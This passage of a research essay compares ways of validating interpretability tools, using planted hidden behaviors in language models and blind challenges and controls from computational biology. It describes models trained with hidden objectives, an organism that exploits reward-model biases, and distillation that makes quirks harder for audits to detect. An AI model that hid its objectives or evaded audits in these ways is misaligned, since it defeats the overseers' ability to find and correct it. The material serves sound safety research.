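In the golden spike data, many of the added RNAs could be identified by their brightness. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found something similar in language models trained to have a known hidden behavior, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

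They studied 33 organisms made from models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. Minder and colleagues ran each organism and the model it came from on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

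*δ* = average of (*h*_organism − *h*_original).

When the researchers translated *δ* into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the organism's training, depending on the type of organism and the model, even though the web text had nothing to do with the planted behaviors. They also used *δ* as a steering vector. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

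Minder and colleagues then tested whether these traces would help an investigating agent. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of organisms. With the traces alone, it did so for 82%. A black-box agent with 50 questions did so for only 39%.

They suspected that the organisms had overfitted. Every document in a training set about cake baking concerns cake baking, so the model can do better on that set by representing the subject all the time. To test this, they removed the trace by replacing one component of each activation with its value in the original model:

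*h*_new = *P* · *h*_original + (1 − *P*) · *h*_organism, with *P* = *δδ*ᵀ/‖*δ*‖².

Here *P* gives the part of an activation that lies along *δ*. The organisms then got worse at predicting their own training documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, showed no clear change on ordinary text.

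The kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Narrowly trained model organisms are therefore a poor substitute for models that acquire a behavior during ordinary training. A tool could score well on these organisms by detecting their constant background signal and still fail on a model that lacks one.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. When the mix had equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant finding only the general subject. But training on the mix also instilled the false facts less firmly, especially in the organisms made from a small Llama model, and a weaker behavior may itself be harder to find.

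### One behavior, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated those two effects by keeping the strength of the behavior nearly constant while varying the training. They made 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and a small Gemma model. The planted quirks were eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

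Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model, using transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, changes or adds less than 2.5% of the examples in the data for OLMo's original preference training and runs that stage again. This is closer to how a developer might introduce a quirk by accident.

Szablewski and colleagues then adjusted the length and intensity of training until the model organisms for each quirk showed it about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. The OLMo models showed the cake-facts quirk on roughly 30% of these prompts, the Italian-food quirk on 12% and the submarine quirk on 77%. For most of the organisms, ordinary answers gave an investigating language model almost no clue to the quirk. The submarine models trained on documents were excluded from the main results because the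 quirk was too visible in their ordinary answers.

Despite this matching, the tools' results differed greatly between training methods. For the logit lens, Szablewski and colleagues took the difference in activations between each organism and its ancestor, translated it into tokens, and added up the probabilities of the tokens related to the quirk. The table shows the results at the last layer of the OLMo models.

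| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0% | <0.1% | 3.4% |
| Later DPO, mixed data | <0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Later DPO, unmixed | 0% | <0.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | <0.1% | <0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | <0.1% | <0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | <0.1% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | <0.1% | excluded |

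A different training method gave the clearest signal for each quirk. Someone who tested the logit lens on only one model could think it excellent or useless, depending on whether that was the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts or the model taught the cake facts with integrated DPO.

The other tools were just as inconsistent:

- **Activation oracles** led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time on average over the trained organisms, but only 10.8% of the time on those made with integrated DPO.
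- **Steering** with the activation difference also worked badly on integrated DPO, which had the lowest or second-lowest score for essentially every quirk and both base models.
- **The Jacobian lens**, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers, gave results similar to the logit lens.
- **SAEs** produced a signal above the noise level for only one of the 12 organisms that Szablewski and colleagues tested with prompts unrelated to the quirks. They tested only one published SAE, on the Gemma models.

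Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores changed little. They didn't have the resources to repeat this for the other quirks. Changing the base model or the source of the training examples did change the results, and sometimes the ranking of the training methods.

Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked well for Minder and colleagues, had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally easy in four. One reason may be that Minder and colleagues' mixed organisms had weaker beliefs as well as weaker traces, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept training until the quirk was equally strong. The two teams also used very different amounts and kinds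 of data, so this explanation remains untested.

### Distillation makes the quirks harder to find

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "student" models by distillation, training each clean model on the answers of an organism built on the other base model. The students of trained organisms showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified only 16.3% of these students, compared with 41.1% of the trained organisms. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%.

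This is probably because a student is trained on its teacher's answers, which are ordinary apart from the quirk, rather than on the odd, narrow documents or rewritten examples used to train the teacher. Distillation also takes little compute. Adding a quirk to a finished model took about half an hour on one older processor, while integrated DPO took about four hours on four high-end processors and requires a developer's original training data.

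But distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Students whose teachers had only followed a written instruction to show the quirk were among the easiest for activation oracles to identify. Some of these students also showed the quirk where they shouldn't have, or revealed it in ordinary answers, so they are a poor test of distillation itself.

All of these scores also depend on having an earlier version of the model without the hidden behavior, which investigators of a real model may lack. For the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts, the logit lens gave quirk-related tokens a total probability of 68.7% when applied to the difference between the two versions' activations, but about 0.001% when applied to the submarine model's activations alone.

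### Checking the organism before testing the tool

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes that researchers validate a model organism before using it to judge interpretability tools. It gives three criteria, two of which compare the organism with the model it was trained from.

1. **The behavior is present.** The organism should show it often when the trigger is there and rarely when someone removes the trigger.
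2. **General ability survives.** The organism should keep its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.
3. **The output looks natural.** Given a written solution to a math problem, a language model should have only a 50% chance of telling whether the organism or the original wrote it. The activation differences that Minder and colleagues studied should contain no tokens related to the planted behavior.

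By one count, all 11 earlier projects examined had measured how often the hidden behavior occurred, but only four had fully measured general knowledge and none had fully measured conversation.

Some model organisms do badly on these checks. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of Pando's models, which had learned to answer with just yes or no. Their normalized scores were 46.7% of the original model's for natural reasoning and 85.7% for conversation. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train new models on the same hidden rules, which recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability.

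Some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may therefore have come from damage to the models. The relationship is only a correlation, though, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would have beaten the ten examples on less damaged models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the logit lens results had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

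Organisms with better validation scores aren't always easier to interpret, though. Wang and colleagues also trained models to show demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. For that bias, organisms with better medical knowledge produced more relevant tokens in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). For a bias that linked women with rheumatoid arthritis, organisms with better conversational ability produced fewer (−0.40). So the validation scores can't serve as a simple correction for how hard an organism is to interpret.

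Advice also differs on whether to mix unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible. Wang and colleagues recommend against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made their organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The organisms copied habits from the added data, such as writing in bullet points. But their unmixed organisms had almost no readable traces, so mixing could only do harm. Someone who finds strong traces in an organism has more reason to try mixing.

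Wang and colleagues suggest moving the organism part of the way back toward the original model instead. If *W*₀ is the original model's weights and *W*₁ the organism's, the merged model has weights

*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*₀ + *q* · *W*₁.

In one organism with an age bias, the bias stayed about as strong when *q* was lowered from 1 to 0.8, but became too weak at 0.6 and below. Merging gave the best combined validation scores for all three medical biases, partly because most of the scores measure similarity to the original model, which merging increases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could optimize for these measures without making an organism more realistic.

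Some projects have started to make similar checks. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports tests at each stage of building a model organism. Training on documents and example conversations made the model's preferences less coherent, reinforcement learning reduced coherence only a little further, and general abilities stayed almost intact throughout.

### Model organisms as a minimum requirement

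A common defense of model organisms is that they can at least rule tools out. Even if success on an organism proves little, a tool that can't find a deliberately planted behavior is unlikely to find one that arose naturally. Zhong and colleagues make this argument for Pando, as did Gupta and colleagues for InterpBench.

The argument works if the organism is easier than the real case in every way that affects the tool. Much of the evidence supports this for organisms with narrow training. Narrow training leaves traces that broad training doesn't, and quirks became harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues used a more realistic method. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect narrow organisms to be easier than models whose bad behavior emerges more diffusely.

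But an organism can also be harder than the real case. The behavior may be too weak, as it apparently was in six of the 13 AuditBench models that failed the stricter check. Training may have damaged the model, as in Pando. And training against confessions may make an organism less likely than a natural model to admit its behavior. A tool's failure is strong evidence against it only if researchers have confirmed that the behavior is present and the model is otherwise intact, and if the tool fails on organisms made in several ways. The evidence against SAEs comes close to meeting this standard, since they added little in AuditBench, Pando and *The Model Organism Lottery*, although all three teams used existing SAEs that nobody had adapted to the organisms.

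When a tool succeeds, it may have detected the training instead of the behavior. To check, researchers can run it on prompts that trigger the behavior and on prompts that don't. Szablewski and colleagues did both with their SAE. On unrelated prompts, only one of the five submarine models gave a signal above the noise, but on military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five did. The SAE was therefore picking up something that appeared mainly on related prompts. A tool that works equally well on random web text, as Minder and colleagues' did, may be detecting traces of the training that a naturally misaligned model wouldn't have.

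## Authors' own comparisons and blind community challenges

People who develop a tool usually choose the data, rival tools and measures for testing it. Computational biologists noticed that such tests nearly always favored the developer's own tool, and some began to organize blind challenges, in which other people make those choices.

### The self-assessment trap

In *The self-assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had compared their own method with others. The authors' method won in what Norel and colleagues call "an unreasonable majority of cases", and no paper presented its method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported their own method as the best used only one or two performance measures. When a paper used more than two, the authors' method usually did not come first on all of them.

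That last pattern is partly to be expected, since winning on five measures is harder than winning on one even if nobody reports selectively. But chance can't explain why no paper presented a method that came second. Some authors whose method lost probably never published. Norel and colleagues also blame selective reporting, which they think is sometimes inadvertent. They also fault referees and journals for requiring authors to judge their own work.

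*The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a genomics meeting where several speakers presented programs for matching short stretches of DNA to a genome. Each speaker showed a table ranking their own program first and another, called Bowtie, second. The blogger concluded only that Bowtie was the best, which was reasonable because none of the speakers had a motive to make Bowtie look good.

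Developers can publish comparisons that favor their own program without cheating. They know which settings suit it and keep improving it until it performs best on the test data, but they may run competing programs with default settings.

One remedy is a neutral comparison. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, a 2022 study of which programs are accurate, used only papers whose main purpose was to compare tools, whose authors generally had no part in developing those tools, and whose test data and measures were sensible. But neutral researchers may use a tool less well than its developers would, as may have happened with the SAEs in AuditBench. In a blind challenge, each team runs its own method, so the losing teams can't blame the organizers for running it badly.

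### How CASP and DREAM keep the answers secret

*Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the first such challenge, on searching text. In biology, the format became prominent through CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and CASP tests programs that predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids.

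In CASP, laboratories that have recently determined a protein's shape by experiment temporarily withhold the result. The organizers give the teams only the sequence, collect their predictions and then compare these with the measured shape. The teams can't tune their programs to the answer because nobody outside the laboratory has seen it. The proteins are also natural, so no program benefits from sharing a simulator's assumptions. Schwartz and colleagues credit CASP with showing that Rosetta was far ahead of its competitors in its day, and later that AlphaFold2 and its successors had replaced programs of that kind.

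The secret answers can still be imperfect. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the most common experimental technique requires an unnatural environment, which can distort a protein, and that some proteins have no single fixed shape. The sample is also uneven. Before a US program that began in 2000 pushed laboratories to study unfamiliar proteins, more than 70% of newly determined structures had a sequence at least 95% similar to that of an earlier one.

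DREAM applied CASP's format to gene networks and related problems. Teams download data from recent unpublished research and try to predict details that the organizers have withheld. According to *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, the organizers score each entry without knowing who submitted it or which method produced it.

Many challenges divide the data into three parts, as *Toward better benchmarking* (2014) describes. Teams develop their methods on the training data, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on the validation data. The organizers use the remaining data only for the final scores.

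Teams can mistake luck for progress on the leaderboard. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a program that are all equally good, and chance typically moves each score by about 0.02 in either direction. The best of the 100 will then score about 0.05 above their true level. Schwartz and colleagues compare this to testing many genes for a link with a disease until one appears significant by luck. DREAM therefore limits the number of submissions and uses untouched final data to check whether the teams' progress was real.

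### DREAM5: 35 methods on four networks

*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest blind test of network inference in the DREAM series. The test compared 35 methods, 29 submitted by participants and six popular ones run by the organizers.

The teams received one simulated dataset and three real ones, from yeast and the bacteria *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. GeneNetWeaver produced the simulated data from the known *E. coli* network with some random links added. The organizers replaced all gene names with codes and didn't reveal the species, so that the teams couldn't look up known links. Each team submitted a ranked list of up to 100,000 links per dataset.

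For *E. coli*, the gold standard was 2,066 links with strong experimental evidence. For yeast, it was a set of links with evidence both that the transcription factor binds near the gene and that the binding site is evolutionarily conserved. Too few links were known in *S. aureus* to score predictions for it.

No method was best on every network. GENIE3 and a method that used analysis of variance (ANOVA) had the best overall scores, but they led only on *E. coli*. Two regression methods had the highest AUPR on the simulated network, and two methods that combine several techniques had the highest on yeast. Biologists also couldn't choose by type of method, because the regression methods ranged from third place overall to fourth from last. Several of these used the same equation and differed mainly in how they resampled the data. The Gaussian noise model that had won DREAM3 placed fifth among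 the eight methods in its category.

The table gives the AUPR of the three methods with the best overall scores and of ENNET, which Sławek and Arodź introduced after the challenge.

| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| ANOVA method | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| TIGRESS (regression) | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| ENNET | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
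| Chance level | about 0.014 | about 0.014 | about 0.017 |

The chance levels reflect a scoring rule that ignores genes with no known link. For *E. coli*, this left roughly 152,000 candidate pairs, of which 2,066 (1.4%) were known links.

ENNET's score was about 31 times chance on the simulated network, 4 times chance on *E. coli* and barely above chance on yeast. It did much better than the three challenge methods on simulated data but worse than all of them on *E. coli*. A developer who reported only the simulated result could have presented ENNET as a large advance.

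On yeast, the four methods score so close to each other and to chance that their order means little. Marbach and colleagues traced the poor yeast results to an assumption shared by nearly all inference methods, that a transcription factor's RNA level rises and falls with that of its targets. They found this to be true in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells control many proteins after making the RNA. The yeast gold standard is also less complete. They think methods for organisms like yeast also need other data, such as where transcription factors bind.

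### Averaging the teams' predictions

Nobody could know in advance which method would suit a new organism, so Marbach and colleagues tried combining them all. They averaged each link's rank across the teams' lists. For instance, a link that three methods rank 10th, 40th and 100th gets an average rank of 50.

Against the 35 individual methods, this consensus ranked first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and it had by far the best overall score. When Marbach and colleagues combined 20 randomly chosen methods, the result ranked first or second 98% of the time. Combinations of different kinds of methods beat combinations of similar ones, and a well-chosen set of three was enough for a clear improvement. The consensus still performed well with bad methods included, as long as they made up no more than about a fifth of the total.

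Averaging works because different methods make different mistakes. Methods based on mutual information or correlation are good at finding loops in which one factor regulates both a second factor and that factor's target. But they tend to predict a false direct link in a simple chain, where the first gene affects the third only through the second. Regression methods are better on chains and worse on loops. Averaging cancels these errors, but it can't remove an error that every method makes. On yeast, where most methods relied on an assumption that didn't hold, the consensus ranked only sixth.

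### Testing the predictions in the laboratory

Marbach and colleagues kept the top 1,688 links of the *E. coli* consensus. About half were already in the gold standard, and the rest could be either errors or discoveries. The team tested 53 of the rest, the predicted targets of five transcription factors.

For each factor, they exposed bacteria to a chemical that activates it and measured how much the expression of each predicted target changed. They repeated this with bacteria that lacked the factor. If the factor controls the target, only the normal bacteria should respond. They therefore calculated

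support = (change in normal bacteria) / (change in bacteria without the factor)

and counted a link as supported if the ratio was above 1.8. If a gene's expression quadruples in normal bacteria and rises by a quarter in the others, the ratio is 4/1.25 = 3.2.

The experiments supported 23 of the 53 links, or 43%, though the gold standard would have counted these as errors. If the same share of all the unconfirmed links is real, the consensus network's precision is about 72% instead of 50%.

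That estimate is rough, because the results varied greatly between factors. The experiments supported 10 of 12 predicted targets for purR, which helps control the production of DNA's building blocks, but none for rhaR, which responds to a particular sugar. The expression data included no experiment with that sugar, so the methods had little to learn from. But the data also included no experiment on copper, and the experiments still supported 4 of 7 predicted targets for a factor that responds to copper. Marbach and colleagues note that the test also can't show that a factor binds to the DNA near its target.

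An incomplete gold standard could also distort the ranking of methods. New discoveries earn no credit, so a method that finds well-studied links will score higher than an equally accurate one that finds unfamiliar links.

### A challenge with a metric that teams could exploit

The organizers of a blind challenge can choose bad measures. The Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute in California launched in 2025, is a recent example. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

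The Arc Institute reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured how the expression of all the other genes changed. According to BiopharmaTrend, the teams got the results for 150 of these genes as training data, the leaderboard used 50, and the organizers kept 100 for the final test. The teams had to predict the missing results. The score combined three measures:

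- **The differential expression score** measures how well a team identifies which genes rise and fall.
- **The mean absolute error** is the average error over all genes.
- **The perturbation discrimination score (PDS)** measures whether each prediction is closer to the true effect of its own perturbation than to those of the others. A perfect set of predictions scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5.

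The Perturbation Discrimination Score (PDS) used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences gene by gene. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* that teams could raise this score by multiplying all their predictions by a large number.

An example with two genes shows why. Suppose the true effect of perturbation A is (6, 4), the true effect of perturbation B is (1, −1), and a team predicts (1, 1) for A. The prediction has the right signs but is too small. Its distance from A is 5 + 3 = 8 and its distance from B is 0 + 2 = 2, so it is closer to B. If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, the distances become 4 + 6 = 10 from A and 9 + 11 = 20 from B. The prediction is now closer to A, although the team has learned nothing new about the cells.

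As the multiplier grows, the measure depends less on size and more on whether the signs are right, especially for the genes that change most. Liu and colleagues used measurements from a leukemia cell line as predictions for the stem cells. The PDS was slightly above 0.5 with the Manhattan distance and nearly 0.8 with a measure that ignores size.

Inflated predictions should have a very high mean absolute error, but almost every model was already worse on that measure than a baseline that predicts average expression, and the rules gave no extra penalty for falling further below the baseline. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the leading teams therefore concentrated on the other two measures. The scoring was exploitable because it combined a measure that rewarded exaggeration with an error measure that, in practice, no longer penalized it.

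Liu and colleagues, whose team scaled its predictions and finished third, argue that scaling isn't "hacking", because distances in many dimensions naturally depend on both size and direction. Their argument is reasonable, since scaling helps only if the predicted directions contain real information. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, from the newsletter gmdbioinformatics (2025), makes the more serious complaint that some transformations of random data scored better than the top models. Liu and colleagues' explanation can't account for those scores, because random predictions still point in random directions after scaling.

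A programming mistake also affected the scores. According to the participant lcmchris, the code for PDS ignored whether a gene's expression had gone up or down for part of the contest, until the organizers corrected it. In a blind challenge, an error like this affects every team, but someone is also more likely to notice it because so many people are looking at the scores.

The organizers didn't want to change the main scoring partway through, so they added a separate Generalist Prize for the best average rank on seven measures. It went to a team from Altos Labs that hadn't placed in the top three. As a simple fix, Liu and colleagues suggest rescaling every prediction to the same total size as the true effect before calculating PDS.

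### The 2026 redesign

For 2026, the organizers scored entries on the average of six measures and made the task harder. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had no perturbation data, only measurements of untreated cells. The leaderboard used three cell lines and the final test used three others. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the scoring was broadened because narrow scoring "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology."

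*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes entering the contest with a system of AI agents that ran 4,550 experiments in 34 days. Teams could submit only two entries a day, so the agents built their own imitation of the official scoring. Its correlation with the official scores rose from 0.24 to about 0.8.

One of the six measures again gave zero for any error above a cutoff. All the system's early entries scored zero on it, so the agents couldn't tell whether a change had reduced or increased the error. After they added the error without the cutoff to their own scoring, they made the largest gain of the campaign.

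The system apparently overfit only slightly, even though it learned to imitate the scoring. Its final entry scored 0.234 on the leaderboard's cell lines and 0.220 on the new ones, on a scale where 0 matches a simple average and 1 matches a repeat of the experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of cells may differ in difficulty, but a developer's own benchmark usually lacks this kind of check.

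The winner, the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.440. 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says the leading teams all started from real measurements in other cells and adapted them to the new ones. Second to seventh place were within 0.02 of each other. Changing only how a program turned its average prediction into individual cells could move a score by 0.004, more than the gap between third and fourth place.

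In its announcement, Illumina credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of perturbation data. The runners-up, two independent researchers, used public data and scored 0.335. Because teams could use any data, the result doesn't show whether Illumina had the best method or the best data. DREAM5 compared methods more directly because it gave every team the same data and hid the gene names. Hiding the names also prevented teams from using outside knowledge that a biologist would normally use.

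### Blind tests in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have run far fewer contests. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper et al., 2024) describes an early one on image classifiers. The organizers had planted trojans in a network, so that it misclassified any image containing certain triggers. Entrants produced pictures meant to reveal the triggers, and the organizers tested whether people hired online could identify the triggers from the pictures. The entries set a new record on the benchmark, but people still couldn't identify the triggers reliably.

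The entrants already knew the main set of triggers, so only the people judging the pictures were blind. A smaller set of secret trojans tested the entrants themselves.

The best-known blind test on a language model is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, and these reward models can have biases. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases that were described in the documents but that its training had never rewarded. Marks and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not just a set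 of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

This audit is a stronger demonstration than an example chosen by the developer, because the teams could have found nothing. But it doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and that data included documents describing the biases, so a team could find the answer by searching for suspicious text. One model and four teams are also too few to show how often such an audit would succeed. AuditBench later addressed both problems.

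### MIB and the BlackboxNLP shared task

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark with two tracks and a public leaderboard. The circuit track tests whether a method can find the parts of a language model that carry out a task, such as simple arithmetic. The causal-variable track tests whether a method can find where the model stores a particular intermediate quantity.

Since nobody has the true circuit for an ordinary language model, MIB tests whether the proposed circuit can do the task on its own. It disables everything outside the circuit *C* and calculates

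*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* measures performance on the task, *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A circuit that performs as well as the whole model gets 1. MIB then combines the results for circuits of different sizes in two ways. One score is higher when *f* is higher, and the other measures how far *f* is from 1.

The second score protects against a problem like the one in the Virtual Cell Challenge. Suppose the whole model scores 4 on the task, the disabled model 0 and a circuit 5, perhaps because the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Then *f* is 1.25. The first score increases with *f*, so it favors this circuit even though the circuit no longer behaves like the model. The second score treats the excess over 1 as an error.

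On the circuit track, the best methods estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to keep. On the other track, a method trained with labels did best, and SAE features were no better than the model's individual neurons.

The BlackboxNLP workshop, a yearly meeting on interpreting language models, then used MIB for a community contest. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the other track. Both tracks produced clear improvements. In the circuit track, some came from combining several methods, as in DREAM5.

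The contest has too few teams to show much about which approaches work best in general. It is also less blind than CASP, because the organizers can hide the test examples, but anyone with the model can calculate the same kind of score on other examples. A high score shows only that a circuit is sufficient for a task when everything else is disabled. The intact model might use a different circuit that is also sufficient.

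### What could replace CASP's unreleased structures?

In a blind challenge, it is easier to hide an answer than to find one worth testing. CASP uses natural proteins, and experiments determine their shapes independently of the competing programs. The hidden objective in the auditing game was also secret, but researchers had planted it in the model.

A model's future behavior is probably the closest substitute. Teams could use their tools to study an ordinary model and submit a written account of what affects its decisions. After the deadline, the organizers would write new prompts, run the model on them and test how well each account predicts the results. If the prompts were written earlier, a team with the weights could run them itself. Karvonen and colleagues' study of prompt edits shows that such experiments require few resources. An investigator without the tools could provide a black-box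 baseline.

This would give exact answers about a natural model, but a correct prediction doesn't prove the explanation behind it is right. The new prompts might also miss the rare situations in which a hidden objective would matter. The organizers could write some prompts for high-stakes situations, but they would have to guess which ones.

Developers could also provide cases from their own models. Suppose a company discovers that a model has accidentally learned an unwanted behavior, and suspects a particular batch of training data. If the company retrains the model without that batch and the behavior disappears, it has good evidence of the cause that doesn't depend on any interpretability tool. It could keep the finding secret for a few months, as CASP's laboratories do, while outside teams examine the original model.

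These cases would be more natural than model organisms but fewer, and retraining a large model is expensive. They would also include only problems already noticed by other means, which might be easier to find than the problems that matter most. Companies would have to let outsiders examine the activations of models whose weights they want to protect, perhaps on the companies' own computers.

Until such cases exist, secret model organisms are the practical choice. Organizers would need to make new ones for every round, using several training methods, since *The Model Organism Lottery* found that a tool's success depends heavily on how the organism was trained. Reusing old ones would be especially risky when the investigators are AI agents, whose training data may describe them.

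## Negative controls and simple baselines

A tool that reports a hidden objective in every model will flag every model that has one. To detect its false positives, researchers need negative controls, which are test cases with nothing to find.

Suppose a company screens 200 models, and 10 of them have a hidden objective. In trials on model organisms, its tool flagged 90% of the models that had one, so the company can expect it to flag 9 of the 10. The tool also flags 10% of clean models, or 19 of the other 190. The false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false, is then

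19 / (19 + 9) ≈ 68%.

Trials on model organisms alone would have revealed the tool's 90% detection rate but not its 10% false positive rate. AuditBench, for example, had no clean models among its targets. The false discovery rate also depends on how common hidden objectives are. If half of the 200 models had one, the tool would flag 90 of them and 10 clean models, so 10% of its flags would be false.

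A simple baseline tests whether a much cruder method would have done just as well. Biologists have had unwelcome surprises from both negative controls and simple baselines.

### Random genes that predict cancer survival

A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined expression serves as a marker. Cancer researchers often derive a signature of some process from mice or cultured cells, show that it is associated with patients' survival, and conclude that the process matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this reasoning in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*.

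Three gene expression signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer were all significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients. The signatures were for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of certain skin cells, and social defeat in mice.

They then collected 47 published breast cancer signatures and compared each with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. To score a set, they reduced its genes to the weighted combination that varied most between patients, split the patients at its median, and compared the survival of the two halves.

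Taken alone, 42 of the 47 signatures were significantly associated with survival. But only 18 had a stronger association than the best 5% of random sets (the paper's abstract implies 19), and 11 had a weaker association than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

Random sets of genes can predict survival because fast-growing tumors are more dangerous and cell division affects a huge number of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the 131 genes that most closely followed a known marker, PCNA, across 36 normal tissues. In the tumors, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index, so a random set almost always includes some of them. Adjusting for the index removed most of the signatures' association with survival. When they shuffled the index among patients before adjusting, the association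 remained, which showed that the adjustment itself wasn't destroying the data.

The random sets therefore contained a real signal, but it was not specific to any proposed process. Venet and colleagues stress that a signature can still be useful to doctors. Their control undermines only the inference from "this signature predicts survival" to "this process matters in cancer".

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends one such signature. It objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It also points out that a biological signature predicts a direction, such as worse survival, while the random sets got credit for either direction. According to the reply, requiring a direction would halve the number of chance successes, and halve it again for signatures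 that combine rising and falling genes.

The objection about direction is fair but makes little difference. In another of Venet and colleagues' tests, 77% of random sets were significant. Halving that twice leaves 19%, still far above the 5% expected if random genes had no connection with survival. Venet and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the 47 published signatures on a second group of patients, where about 30% of the signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

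### Deep networks and simple addition

Biologists want to predict what happens to a cell when they switch a gene on or off, without doing the experiment. Several groups have built deep networks for this, including foundation models trained on millions of cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven of these networks with almost trivial methods.

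The first test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline never saw a pair. It predicts the expression after activating genes A and B as

*y*(A and B) = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(control),

where each *y* is a list of expression levels on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's level is 2 in untreated cells, 3 after activating A and 2.5 after activating B, the prediction is 3.5.

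All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. That baseline can't predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of the individual effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested those separately. In that test, no network beat a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

In the second test, the networks predicted the effects of perturbing single genes absent from the training data. None consistently beat either of the two baselines, a linear model and the average of all the perturbations in the training data. For most genes, the predictions from three of the networks stayed the same whichever gene was perturbed.

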